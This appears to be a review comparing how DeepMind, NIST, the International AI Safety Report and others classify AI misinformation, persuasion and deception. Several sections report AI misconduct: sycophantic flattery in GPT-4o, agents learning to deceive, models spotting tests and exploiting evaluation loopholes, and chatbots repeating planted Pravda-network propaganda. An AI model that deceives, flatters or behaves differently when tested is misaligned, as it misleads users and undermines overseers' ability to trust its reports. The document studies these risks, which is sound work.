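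| Task | Participants | Effect of AI | Effect of humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading political propaganda | 8,221 | +21.2 | +23 |
| Reading arguments on policy issues | 25,982 | +9 | +8 |
| Discussing policy issues, two or more turns | 76,977 | +12 | Not measured |
| Discussing a conspiracy theory, three turns | 2,190 | −16.5 (less belief) | Not measured |
| Answering trivia questions after a conversation | 1,242 | +17 | +9 |
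| Writing about social media with AI suggestions, five minutes | 1,506 | +13 | Not measured |
| Doing a task while a model tries to cause errors, 30 minutes | 108 | +40 (error rate) | Not measured |

The rows are not directly comparable because the researchers measured different things. Changing someone's answer to a trivia question is easier than changing a belief that matters to them. The largest effect also comes from the smallest study. Comparisons between AI and humans within a row are more informative. AI-written text was about as persuasive as human-written text, which in the propaganda study came from real covert campaigns. In the trivia study, which used conversation, AI had nearly twice the effect of the human participants, who were not experts.

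*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants to find out what makes a model persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added about 1.8 points to a model's persuasive effect. Changes after the initial training made more difference. Post-training a model for persuasion increased its effect by as much as 51% in relative terms, and instructing it to use a particular strategy increased the effect by as much as 27%. Personalising the arguments had a smaller effect.

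Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims that the models made. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The most persuasive models tended to fill their answers with factual claims and evidence, some of which were wrong.

The false claims may not have been what persuaded people, since a model that makes more claims has more chances to make a mistake. But the result still complicates the division between misinformation and disinformation. A campaign manager could train a model to win arguments, without asking it to lie, and end up with one that makes more false statements.

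By early 2026, studies had found that AI could match human experts at writing persuasive text, according to Bengio and colleagues. The other comparisons they cite were with non-experts.

The experiments support DeepMind's prediction about interactive disinformation more than its prediction about personalised disinformation. Bengio and colleagues report that longer and more personal interactions tend to make AI more persuasive. But among researchers who tailored arguments to the participant, some found a gain of about three points and others found little or none.

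In an experiment that Bengio describes, people rated fake news written by AI as about 20% less accurate than fake news written by humans, but they shared both at a rate of about 12%. So a disinformation campaign may not need readers to find a story very believable for them to share it.

### What real campaigns have achieved

Evidence from outside the laboratory is much weaker. In 2024 Bengio wrote that people were thought to have used deepfakes against political opponents in several recent national elections. He called the effect "potentially significant" but said there was little scientific evidence about it.

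Disinformation is older than generative AI. Bengio cites a systematic review of 99 empirical studies of fake news, of which only eight tried to measure its direct impact. These eight generally found that few people consumed or spread much fake news, and that those who did belonged to particular groups. This casts doubt on the idea that fake news has decided elections, but it doesn't mean that people are hard to manipulate. Bengio also notes that fake news can have effects its makers didn't intend.

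According to the 2026 edition, AI companies that investigated influence operations using their products found little evidence that people shared the content widely, and AI-generated material accounts for only about 1% of the misleading content flagged on social media. Bengio and colleagues conclude that there is limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation is common in the real world or works better than manipulation by humans.

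Both findings probably miss some cases. A company can only investigate the operations it detects, and it cannot easily monitor people who run an openly available model on their own computers. The 1% figure depends on someone recognising that AI made the content, which is especially difficult with text. In one study, people who talked to GPT-4o for five minutes mistook its writing for a human's 77% of the time. Still, the undercount would have to be very large for AI to account for most misleading content on social media.

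Fraud has more documented successes than propaganda. Bengio reports cases in which criminals used fake audio or video to get bank executives to transfer millions of dollars, and others in which people sent smaller sums to someone they took for a relative in trouble. There are no reliable statistics on how often this happens, partly because banks and victims are often reluctant to report it. A criminal can profit from one victim, while a propagandist usually needs to influence thousands of people.

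### Production or distribution

In the International report, the main dispute about influence campaigns is over what limits them. Language models make content easier to produce, which should make propagandists much more effective if they lack convincing content, but should make little difference if they already have enough and can't get people to see it.

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made the sceptical case in *Misinformation Reloaded?*, a 2023 article. They argued that there is already more misinformation than people want to read and a small minority consume most of it, so more of it would reach few new readers. Propagandists could already make high-quality fakes with existing tools, they wrote, but often don't bother because a real photograph with a false caption works well enough. They also doubted that personalised messages would be much more persuasive, and noted that people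 still have to see a message and pay attention to it.

Bengio raised similar doubts in 2024. Some experts thought that distribution was the main obstacle, and some research suggested that "cheapfakes", made with simple editing rather than generative AI, might do as much harm as deepfakes. In 2025 Bengio reported that experts had not reached a consensus. The 2026 edition leans somewhat towards the sceptics. Bengio and colleagues write that distributing content often costs more than generating it, and that outside experiments people have more to lose from being wrong and may hear opposing views.

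Simple arithmetic supports the sceptics in the case of ordinary propaganda. Suppose a campaign spends a fifth of its budget on writing and the rest on reaching people. If a language model cuts the cost of writing by 70%, the total budget falls by only 14%. Better writing would not help much either. In the study of written policy arguments, AI-written arguments moved readers by nine points and human-written ones by eight. If those effects held in a real campaign, switching to AI would gain one point per reader, while doubling the audience would double the total effect.

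But the distribution argument is weaker when the target has to read whatever arrives. A government agency that holds a public consultation has promised to accept comments, so someone who wants to fake a majority only needs to write them. Consumer complaints are similar, because a company normally has to respond to them. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that complaints written with AI were nine percentage points more likely to win compensation than those written by humans. Better writing seems to have made a difference there without needing an audience.

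Conversation is another exception. A human propagandist can talk to only a few people at a time, so labour seriously limits this kind of persuasion. A language model removes that limit, and experiments since 2023 suggest that it can argue at least as well as most people. Simon, Altay and Mercier wrote before most of this evidence existed, but their point about attention still applies, because a voter can close the chat window. However, a company whose chatbot already has millions of users would not have to find an audience.

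Distribution can also be cheap when other people share the content voluntarily, as they did with the Pentagon image. Bengio notes that social media algorithms often promote content that gets a reaction over content that is accurate. This does not settle the dispute, because an algorithm can promote a crude fake made by a human in the same way.

The sceptics' case is therefore strongest for static propaganda aimed at a mass audience. It is weaker for fake consultation responses, targeted fraud and long conversations, one of which Weidinger and colleagues considered the biggest disinformation risk.

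If the main constraint on disinformation is producing it, it makes sense to restrict access to models or watermark their output with hidden signatures that identify it as AI-generated. But moderately skilled users can often remove watermarks, and Bengio and colleagues report that labelling content as AI-generated has not proved effective at reducing manipulation. They also report that fake-news detectors tend to flag text by language models even when it is true.

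If distribution is the main constraint, social media companies can do more than AI developers. They can use human moderators, label misleading posts and assess the credibility of sources. Bengio considers these methods relatively effective at limiting the reach of manipulative content, but notes concerns about free speech. Unlike watermarks in a language model's output, these methods can also work against propaganda written by humans.

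## Falsehoods that fit neither group

Sorting falsehoods by intent is easy when one person uses a chatbot and is either honest or not. It is harder when one person plants a falsehood and another receives it, or when nobody meant to mislead but the answer was not exactly a mistake either. Four cases test the division:

- A chatbot invents a health claim, and a user who believes it forwards it to thousands of people.
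- A propagandist fills web pages with false stories so that chatbots will repeat them.
- A chatbot tells a user what he wants to hear.
- A model makes a statement that its own internal workings mark as false.

None of the three documents discusses exactly these cases, so the entries in the table are inferences from their definitions and categories.

| Case | Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | NIST, 2024 | Bengio and colleagues, 2026 |
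|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarded health claim | Misinformation harms | Confabulation, then information integrity once people spread it | Reliability challenges (malfunction) |
| Seeded web pages | Misinformation harms by mechanism, disinformation by definition | Information integrity; possibly information security | Influence and manipulation (malicious use) for the propagandist; reliability challenges for the chatbot |
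| Flattery | Misinformation harms if it confirms a false belief; human-computer interaction harms if it exploits trust | Human-AI configuration; confabulation if the answer is false | Influence and manipulation (malicious use) |
| Model contradicts its own workings | Misinformation harms; human-computer interaction harms if the model has learned to deceive | Confabulation | Reliability challenges or loss of control (both malfunction) |

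### The forwarded claim and the planted one

Nobody in the first case meant any harm, so all three documents would treat the chatbot's answer as an error. But the chatbot misled only the user, who then misled thousands by forwarding the answer. NIST deals with this most easily, because its definition of misinformation also covers people who spread content, so a user who forwards a falsehood in good faith belongs under information integrity. The International report's reliability chapter covers the chatbot's answer, but no chapter of the 2026 edition is specifically about people who share mistakes in good faith.

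The forwarded claim may also end up in a model's training data. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton et al., DeepMind, 2021) warned that text written by language models would appear on the web and then be used for training, which could make models more confident in their own output. By then, the claim would be hard to trace to one chatbot's mistake.

In the second case, a propagandist publishes a false story on the web to mislead people but never uses the chatbot, and the person who does use it asks an honest question. Weidinger and colleagues describe malicious uses as harms from people who use a language model to do damage, which neither person does here. In explaining misinformation harms, they list deliberate disinformation in the training text as one reason why models make false statements, so the chatbot's answer is a misinformation harm by mechanism. But the planted story also meets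 their definition of disinformation, and they do not explain whether the mechanism or the definition should decide the classification.

NIST avoids the problem by putting misinformation and disinformation in one category. It could also classify the propagandist's planted pages as data poisoning, the corruption of training data to change a model's behaviour, which it covers under information security. In the International report's scheme, the propagandist's campaign is malicious use, while a chatbot's inability to tell a propaganda site from a newspaper is a reliability problem. Both descriptions are accurate, but different people would need to act on each.

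The best-known suspected example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. In March 2025, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this account later that year in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They tested four chatbots and found that about 5% of answers repeated disinformation and about 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites.

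The two rates differ at least partly because they came from different questions. NewsGuard started with claims it knew the network had promoted, and some of its prompts imitated a person trying to produce propaganda. Neither figure is the rate an ordinary user would encounter.

The reason chatbots repeat the stories matters more for classification. Alyukov and colleagues found that when chatbots cited these sites, it was usually on narrow topics with little reliable coverage, which the researchers call data voids. If that is the main cause, a chatbot could avoid repeating most of the stories by declining to answer when it finds only poor sources. This remedy for unreliability would work whether or not anyone planted the pages. A propagandist who did plant them would still be acting maliciously, even if no chatbot repeated the stories.

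### Deception without intent

Weidinger and colleagues write that when a model's output causes a false belief in a user, this "may be best understood as 'deception'", whatever anyone intended. They leave out nonsensical output because few people would believe it. They add that an answer that is misleading or omits something critical can cause a harmful false belief without being strictly false. All four cases could count as deception in this sense if someone ends up believing something false.

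In the same sentence they cite Kenton and co-authors, who use a narrower definition. Kenton and co-authors adapted it from research on animal signals, and it has three conditions:

1. A person registers something, Y, from the AI system. Y may be the withholding of a signal.
2. The person responds in a way that benefits the system and that would be appropriate if Y meant X.
3. X is not true.

A bird that gives a false alarm call and eats the food that the others abandon would meet the conditions, where Y is the call and X is the presence of a predator. The conditions can be applied without deciding what the bird believes or intends. Biologists call this functional deception. In intentional deception, the signaller must intend to create a false belief. Kenton and co-authors prefer the functional version for AI because attributing intent to existing systems is difficult, and may remain so for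 future ones.

For an AI system, "benefit" can mean a higher reward or a lower error score in training. A false statement that brings the system no benefit is an error, not deception. This distinction is useful in practice because developers control what earns a reward, so they may be able to stop rewarding deception. They may never eliminate all errors, which have many causes, including chance.

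An ordinary hallucination is therefore deception in the broad sense if the user believes it, but it is deception in the narrow sense only if the user's response benefits the model. This sometimes happens during training, when human raters reward a confident, made-up answer. The same false sentence could then be deception in the narrow sense from one model but not from another, because developers trained them differently.

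The narrow definition still includes white lies, because Kenton and co-authors want people to know whether an AI system's statements are true even when a falsehood might help them. They also added the clause on withheld signals, which the original definition for animals leaves out. Biologists mostly study signals between animals they do not expect to cooperate, whereas people want an AI system to cooperate with them.

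Kenton and co-authors study unintended harm that results from a fault by the system's designers. They exclude malicious use and accidents in which a user misunderstands the output. The deception they describe would fit most naturally in the International report's malfunction group.

### Telling users what they want to hear

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with its user. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. The company explained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. Nobody had asked for a dishonest model, and the training had worked in the sense that it produced the kind of answers it rewarded.

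Flattery is difficult to classify because it need not be false. A chatbot that calls a mediocre business plan promising may make no statement that a fact-checker could mark as wrong. Weidinger and colleagues have no entry for flattery, but parts of it appear in two of their areas. Under misinformation, they warn that a model can make a person more confident in an unfounded opinion he already holds, which may increase polarisation. Under human-computer interaction, they describe a "yea-sayer" effect, in which a chatbot agrees with a user who introduces a harmful stereotype. That area also covers nudging and the exploitation of trust. They cite evidence that people respond socially to a humanlike chatbot even when they know it is not human, so praise can still affect them.

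Kenton and co-authors treat charm, such as compliments, praise and superficial sympathy, as a possible form of manipulation. They propose that an AI system manipulates a person when the person responds in a way that benefits the system for at least one of three reasons: the system has bypassed the person's rational deliberation, the person has adopted a faulty mental state, or the system is putting pressure on the person. None of these requires a false statement. They acknowledge that the definition may be too broad. Philosophers disagree about what counts as bypassing someone's reason even when the manipulator is human.

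Bengio and colleagues describe a shift of attention from broadcasting misleading content to flattery and emotional exploitation. This shift also affects who can check the message. When a broadcaster sends one message to many people, others can find it, check it and perhaps block the sender. A flattering chatbot bases its message on each user's own opinions, so the message differs from user to user and there is no sender to block.

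Flattery doesn't fit well in the International report's malicious-use group when no user means harm. The report's chapter on human autonomy, which covers reliance on AI, seems at least as suitable. A company might knowingly keep a flattering model because customers like it, without wanting to mislead them. Under NIST's definition, false praise from such a model would be disinformation only if someone meant to deceive or harm.

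### When a model's workings disagree with its answer

A language model performs a long series of calculations before it produces a word. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to predict from the intermediate results whether a statement is true. Sometimes the probe's prediction and the model's answer disagree, which suggests that the model had information it did not use.

This differs from the errors the DeepMind team considered when explaining why models produce falsehoods. A developer can give a model that lacks a fact access to a search engine, but that may not help if the model already represents the fact and outputs something else. NIST's definition of confabulation covers both situations, since it requires only that the content be false and confidently stated.

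Weidinger and colleagues discuss software that learns to deceive, but under human-computer interaction. In a 2017 experiment by Lewis and co-authors, software agents negotiating with each other learned to deceive simply by pursuing their goals. Weidinger and colleagues took this as a sign that chatbots could learn to deceive or nudge people, and labelled this an anticipated risk.

Evidence that a model internally represents a statement as false is not enough to establish deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that telling strategic deception from a reflexive response requires knowing what the model believes, and that a model's beliefs change easily with context. Models also tend to treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A model writing a story about dragons may represent its sentences as false without deceiving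 the person who asked for the story.

Philosophers also disagree about what a belief is. Some think it is reasonable to attribute a belief to a system whenever doing so helps predict its behaviour. Others think the system must have an internal structure that represents what it believes. A probe provides more direct evidence of belief under the second view. Under the first, a probe's reading would matter mainly if it helped predict what the model did next.

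The International report would classify both an honest error and a strategic lie by a model as malfunctions, as long as no user intended harm. The two could still belong in different chapters, since a system that misleads the people who supervise it is closer to loss of control than to unreliability. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that answers truthfully in a test may therefore not do so elsewhere, which makes it harder to tell which chapter a failure belongs in.

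### How DeepMind redrew the line

The DeepMind team published a shorter version of their taxonomy, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022). It still has six areas and 21 risks, but it defines misinformation risks more explicitly, as those that arise "without malicious intent of the user". The team kept two of the three misinformation risks from 2021 as separate entries: spreading false or misleading information, and causing material harm with it. They moved the third, leading users into unethical or illegal acts, into the entry on material harm.

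The new wording resolves the case of the seeded web pages. The user asks in good faith, so the chatbot's answer is misinformation, no matter who wrote the pages. But the wording is too broad in other cases. If a company builds a chatbot to mislead its customers, the customers are the users and have no malicious intent, so the output would fit the definition of misinformation. It would also fit the definition of malicious use, because the company is using the model to cause harm.

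The revision also dropped the claim that any false belief caused by a model is best understood as deception. In 2022 Weidinger and colleagues wrote only that such a belief may threaten the user's autonomy and pose later safety risks. Their introduction to the area still mentions "unintentionally misinforming or deceiving a person", however. They list deception that a chatbot learns as a way to reach a goal separately, under human-computer interaction, and still class it as an anticipated risk.

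Disinformation changed from an anticipated risk to an observed one, although the evidence was still mostly about what models could write. For example, one finding was that human raters could not distinguish machine-written fake news from fake news written by people.

The team even moved one error to a different area when they focused on a different consequence of it. In 2021 they cited GPT-3's tendency to replace rare names with common ones as an example of misinformation. In 2022 they cited it as evidence of exclusionary norms, part of the area on discrimination, because it leaves out rare names.

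Consequences became more important still in the next version. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, extended the taxonomy to images, audio and video. They divided misinformation harms into three new risks:

- spreading false beliefs
- eroding trust in public information
- polluting the information ecosystem, for example by filling Wikipedia with inaccurate content

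The first risk concerns what people come to believe, while the other two concern information that the public shares. Bad medical or legal advice no longer has its own entry, but it appears in a case study. The case study defines misinformation as false or misleading information that people spread "often unintentionally", so misinformation is now typically unintentional but doesn't have to be. Influence operations, fraud and defamation are still classified as malicious use.

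The list illustrates the spread of false beliefs with a real example, a synthetic video of a nuclear explosion that prompted mass panic. It cites the same news article that the case study cites for the fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon, so both passages probably refer to the same incident. Choosing an area for the fake under the 2021 scheme would have required knowing why its maker produced it, while the 2023 classification required only that people believed it.

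Weidinger and colleagues also moved persuasion and manipulation to an area on human autonomy and integrity, where the category covers exploiting users' trust or pushing them to act against their will. The same area includes emotional or material dependence on a model. Flattery would be easier to place in this area than in the 2021 scheme.

"Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems" recommends evaluating every risk at three levels: what the system can do, what happens when people use it, and what happens across society. If a chatbot invents a health claim and a user forwards it, a test of factual accuracy could detect the error, an experiment with users could measure how many people believe it, and a study of public information could look for wider effects. The paper also notes that accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether content will mislead anyone, since hardly anyone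 would believe a fake video of a cat scuba diving.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe a database of 1,725 risks that they extracted from 74 documents. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland maintain the database. To sort the risks by topic, the researchers started with DeepMind's 2022 categories and revised them where risks did not fit. They chose DeepMind's taxonomy partly because it was comprehensive and widely cited.

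The risks that most often failed to fit concerned system safety, security and failures of governance. The boundary between misinformation and malicious use survived, and the repository has two subcategories of misinformation:

- *False or misleading information* covers AI systems that inadvertently produce or spread incorrect or deceptive information.
- *Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality* covers personalised misinformation that shows people only what matches their existing beliefs and so weakens their shared sense of reality.

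Large disinformation campaigns, fraud and targeted manipulation all come under malicious actors. The researchers began with DeepMind's categories, so their agreement with DeepMind does not independently support the boundary. They acknowledge that starting from an existing framework imposes a particular "lens".

The repository also classifies risks by cause, which makes it more useful for the difficult cases. Slattery and colleagues record whether a human or an AI system caused each risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after the system's release. They call a risk intentional if its outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal. An AI system can therefore cause an intentional risk, which is impossible in the DeepMind scheme, where only people have intentions. A model that deceives its supervisors to reach a goal could count as such a risk, and the repository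 has a category for systems with conflicting goals that explicitly mentions deception.

The seeded web pages are still hard to classify. The disinformation category covers people who use AI systems to run campaigns, and it is debatable whether someone who writes pages for a chatbot to find is using it. The timing also depends on whether the pages enter the model's training data before release or the chatbot finds them through a search afterwards. Flattery could count as overreliance if users become dependent, or as pollution of the information ecosystem if the chatbot tells them false claims that match their beliefs.

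The researchers coded about 35% of the risks as intentional and 35% as unintentional. For the rest, the source documents did not clearly specify intent, so a taxonomy that relies on intent cannot sort those risks from their descriptions.

Slattery and colleagues say that AI-generated disinformation could fit both the misinformation and malicious-actor domains, but they coded each risk only in the most relevant one. A count of the risks in the misinformation domain will therefore miss some that involve false information. A single reviewer coded each risk, and the team has not yet tested whether outsiders would make the same choices.

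The first version of the repository, released in 2024, drew on 43 documents. Of these, 44% covered misinformation in some form and only 12% covered pollution of the information ecosystem. In the 2026 version, the average document covered eight of the repository's 24 subcategories. These figures measure how often taxonomies mention a risk. The researchers did not record how severe or likely each risk was, so the 12% figure is not evidence that pollution of the information ecosystem is a minor danger.

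## Harm to individuals and harm to public trust

A wrong answer from a chatbot can harm the person who asked the question. If wrong answers are common enough, people may also lose trust in information generally. Both harms belong to the misinformation area of the DeepMind taxonomy. Weidinger and colleagues describe harms ranging from misinforming, deceiving or manipulating one person, through material harm, to a loss of shared trust between members of a community.

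### From one user to a whole society

In one of the DeepMind paper's invented exchanges, a user has a sudden headache, feels faint and sick, and sees double. The chatbot answers that the user is probably hungover. According to a footnote, these are symptoms of an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel that can burst, and the user needs emergency help. Wrong advice about which drugs or weapons are legal could also harm users by leading them to commit a crime unintentionally or lose money.

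False information about less sensitive subjects can also be dangerous. In another exchange, a chatbot says that people in the UK drive on the right, and a visitor who believed it could cause an accident.

The harm to society is less direct. Weidinger and colleagues write that once enough people have absorbed misinformation, it may increase distrust and undermine society's "shared epistemology", its common ways of working out what is true. That could in turn undermine democratic decisions. They take this concern from a 2020 report on "epistemic security" by Elizabeth Seger and co-authors. Seger later joined the writing groups of the 2025 and 2026 International reports.

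This account combines the problem of people trusting a chatbot too much, and so believing its wrong answers, with the problem of people trusting accurate newspapers too little. Weidinger and colleagues don't explain how one leads to the other. The most likely link is that people who discover they have believed a chatbot's false answer may become suspicious of other sources too. If so, an error that nobody notices could badly injure someone without affecting public trust.

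Some harms affect a group of people rather than one person or the whole public. For example, a model may present a majority opinion as a fact, which could further marginalize minority views. This affects the group even if none of its members has used the model.

NIST also describes harm at both scales, but spreads the discussion over several parts of the Profile. Its main example of individual harm is a confabulated summary of a patient's records, which could lead a doctor to make the wrong diagnosis or recommend the wrong treatment for someone who never used the model. Under data privacy, NIST adds that a system could infer something false about a person, who may not be a user either, and that an organisation could then use the inference to make a decision against them.

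NIST lists the long-term effect of disinformation on trust in public institutions as an example of a risk that develops slowly. This is narrower than DeepMind's concern, which includes distrust caused by unintentional errors. But NIST mentions both causes in its section on information integrity, where its example is the fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon.

The image is good evidence of societal harm, but weaker evidence of lost trust. The stock market fell because people believed a fake, not because they had stopped believing real pictures, and the drop was brief. To find an effect on trust, researchers would have to test whether investors were slower to believe the next genuine photograph.

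### A model that is right 99% of the time

In their discussion of public trust, Weidinger and colleagues write that a model that is right 99% of the time is arguably more hazardous than one that is right 50% of the time. People are more likely to rely heavily on the more accurate model, so its mistakes could have more serious consequences. They give no figures for how much people rely on either kind of model.

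Some simple arithmetic shows what the claim would require. Suppose that harm occurs whenever someone acts on a wrong answer without checking it. The number of harmful acts per 100 answers is then

H = 100 · e · r

where e is the share of answers that are wrong and r is the share of wrong answers that people act on unchecked. The values of r in the table are invented.

| Model | Wrong answers per 100 | Share acted on unchecked | Harmful acts per 100 answers |
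|---|---|---|---|
| Right 50% of the time | 50 | 1% | 0.5 |
| Right 50% of the time | 50 | 5% | 2.5 |
| Right 99% of the time | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |

The better model does more harm than the poor one if people act on 1% of the poor model's errors, but less if they act on 5%. The poor model makes 50 times as many errors, so the better model does more harm only if people are more than 50 times as likely to act on each of its errors without checking. That likelihood can't exceed 100%, so on this measure the better model can't do more harm if people act on 2% or more of the poor model's errors.

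That condition is hard to meet. People might ignore a model that produced obvious nonsense half the time, but a language model's mistakes are usually well written. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by 40 experts, points out that fluent text is easier to produce than factual text, and that users often treat confident language as a sign of reliability. If users judged only by the writing, they would trust both models about equally, and the poor model would do about 50 times as much harm as the good one.

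The claim is more plausible if people also ask the better model more questions, and more important ones. Suppose they ask it five times as many questions, and each error they act on does five times as much damage because they ask about medicine instead of trivia. Unchecked reliance would then only have to be a little more than twice as high for the better model to do more total harm. Weidinger and colleagues may have had something like this in mind, since they mention "more serious consequences".

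The formula also leaves out whether people receive the same errors. In a footnote, NIST warns of "algorithmic monocultures", in which many organisations rely on one model and can all fail at once. If a popular model gives millions of people the same wrong answer, they cannot find the mistake by comparing answers, which matters more for public knowledge than for harm to any one person.

The accurate model could still be better overall, even if it causes more harm. If people trusted its right answers as much as its wrong ones, they would act on about 89 right answers in every 100, compared with less than one from the poor model. Weidinger and colleagues leave benefits out of their paper and say a full ethical evaluation would have to include them. It would also depend on the alternative, since a 99% accurate chatbot could be an improvement for someone who has no doctor, but not for someone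 who uses it instead of a good one.

The argument is most useful as a warning against measuring harm by error rate alone. Halving a model's error rate does not halve the harm if users then check its answers half as often.

### How often people check the answers

NIST similarly predicts that as generative AI becomes more reliable, people may come to rely on it too much, which can make the risks of confabulation worse.

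Bengio and colleagues report a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. A company could therefore increase unchecked reliance without improving the model, through advertising or by making answers easier to accept.

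Research on older kinds of automation found a similar pattern in aviation and monitoring tasks, where people missed problems that the system failed to flag and followed its incorrect advice. Bengio and colleagues add that the size of the effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether the user is accountable for the result. Early experiences with a system also strongly influence how people use it later, so a model that does well on a user's first few questions may keep the user's trust when the questions get harder.

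Checking also takes skill, which people may lose if they seldom use it. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. In another study, of 666 people, heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a questionnaire about critical thinking. The questionnaire relied on self-assessment, and the result could be partly because people who dislike checking things are keener on AI. Bengio and colleagues call for further research on both points.

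Bengio cites studies suggesting that people can often distinguish true information from false, but lack the incentive to do so on social media, where they care more about other things. This fits the annotation experiment, in which extra effort also made a difference.

These findings support the first half of the DeepMind argument, that people can trust a machine too much and miss its mistakes. They don't test the comparison between a model that is correct 99% of the time and one that is correct 50% of the time. To test that, researchers could randomly assign people to models with different error rates and count how many wrong answers each person acted on. This would be fairly easy in a laboratory, but outside researchers would struggle to repeat it with real products because they have little access to usage data.

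Employers can influence reliance without waiting for these results. Bengio and colleagues mention a proposal for "reliance drills", which periodically test whether employees depend too heavily on an AI system. They also mention making people more accountable for their decisions and teaching them what AI can and can't do. But many people use AI because it saves effort, and checking every answer would remove much of that advantage.

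### Societal harm that is not "systemic"

The 2025 International AI Safety Report has a chapter called "Harm to individuals through fake content", which covers people who use AI to make fakes, such as scams and deepfakes. Bengio notes that exposing a fake may not restore the victim's standing in their community. The report classifies a chatbot's wrong medical advice separately, under reliability, in the malfunction group.

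In 2025 the report's chapter on manipulating public opinion was in the malicious-use group, although readers might look for harm to public trust in the systemic group. The report grouped harms by origin, as in NIST's footnote 5. The six chapters in the systemic group covered the labour market, the global divide in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright.

The table gives examples of how scale and group can differ. The groups follow the 2025 edition's contents page, while the scales and the choice of examples are interpretations.

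| Harm | Scale | Group in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a patient wrong medical advice | Individual | Malfunction |
| A criminal imitates a relative's voice to get money | Individual | Malicious use |
| A campaign uses fake content to sway public opinion | Societal | Malicious use |
| A model leaks one person's medical details | Individual | Systemic risk |
| AI reduces employment across an industry | Societal | Systemic risk |

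Bengio's report does not classify effects on public opinion as "systemic", even though they are societal in scale. A privacy leak can count as systemic even if it harms only one person. A reader of only the systemic chapters would wrongly conclude that the report does not cover public trust.

The 2025 scheme had no good category for unintended distrust. Bengio discusses it in the chapter on manipulation, where he reports a worry that people may come to distrust information in general as AI produces more of it, whether accurate, intentionally false or unintentionally false. Accurate and unintentionally false messages need not involve a malicious user, but the chapter is still in the malicious-use group.

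### The 2026 chapter on human autonomy

The 2026 edition added a chapter on human autonomy to the systemic group, which gave unintended effects on people's beliefs a better place. Bengio and colleagues describe autonomy as the capacity for self-rule, which includes having one's own values and motives, and having the opportunity and ability to act on them. Both depend on competence, which includes understanding one's situation and making plans.

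Bengio and colleagues warn that AI may lower the quality of the information people use to make decisions, by introducing subtle errors or telling users what they want to hear. It may also lower the quality of the information institutions use to make decisions about people. These effects can occur without a malicious user, and they can grow simply because more people use AI.

Hallucination now appears in two of the report's three groups. The report classifies it as a malfunction when discussing how well a product works, and as a contributor to a systemic risk when discussing the effects on people who get much of their information from AI. Bengio and colleagues link the two discussions with a cross-reference.

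But the chapter is mostly about individuals rather than public trust. It covers whether they can think critically and form their own judgements, and whether they become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. It does consider how these effects might add up. People with weaker decision-making skills might be worse at overseeing AI in critical sectors, which could make institutions less accountable. Losses of autonomy might also accumulate across economic, political and social systems until they caused wider damage. Bengio and colleagues call these possibilities "highly speculative" and say that researchers lack methods for detecting them.

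The chapter also focuses mainly on people who trust AI too much, whereas the DeepMind paper's societal concern is that people will trust shared sources too little. Both could happen at once, because someone who believes everything a chatbot says might also distrust all newspapers.

AI also has some good effects on information. Bengio and colleagues note that it can explain complicated subjects in medicine and public health, and can help people discuss divisive issues constructively. A fair estimate of its effect on public knowledge would include the people it has informed correctly.

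### Two accounts that begin with society

Some later writers start with the information that a society shares, instead of with a misinformed user. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Iason Gabriel, Arianna Manzini, Geoff Keeling and colleagues, most of them at Google, consider AI systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. Their chapter on misinformation describes four risks to the information ecosystem:

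- People who trust an assistant may become more susceptible to misinformation.
- An assistant that tries to meet its user's expectations may give ideologically biased information, which could damage political debate.
- Large amounts of plausible but poor information may erode trust in shared knowledge.
- Propagandists may use assistants for covert and closely targeted disinformation.

The first of the four risks is an individual's misplaced trust, but it is presented as a problem for the whole ecosystem. The chapter on misinformation also covers deliberate disinformation, which the 2021 taxonomy classified separately. Wrong medical or legal advice, which had its own entry in 2021, is not one of the four risks. Gabriel also co-wrote the 2021 paper, so the change reflects a different way of organising the subject more than a disagreement between rival groups.

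The United Nations panel has a much broader subject. The UN General Assembly established it in 2025, and its members serve in a personal capacity. The United Nations (2026) released the panel's preliminary report on 1 July and expects the first comprehensive report in 2027. The panel's co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, and Yoshua Bengio. Bengio also chairs the International report, so the panel's agreement with that report is not independent confirmation.

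The United Nations panel discusses falsehood mainly under the heading "Artificial intelligence can erode the shared reality". It names three consequences for public institutions:

- *Epistemic erosion* is a gradual weakening of people's collective ability to tell truth from falsehood.
- *The liar's dividend* is what a dishonest person gains from the existence of deepfakes, because real evidence becomes easier to deny.
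- *Synthetic consensus* is AI-generated content that simulates broad public agreement where there is none.

The last of these is close to the false majority opinions in the DeepMind paper. The liar's dividend is harder to fit into a taxonomy of false output, because the AI need not produce anything. A politician can dismiss a genuine recording as a deepfake because people know that deepfakes exist, and no test of a model's accuracy would detect that lie.

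The panel also warns that AI-mediated news could make it harder for journalism to pay for itself. Even an accurate AI summary of an article might take readers away from the newspaper that published it, which would weaken a source of reliable information.
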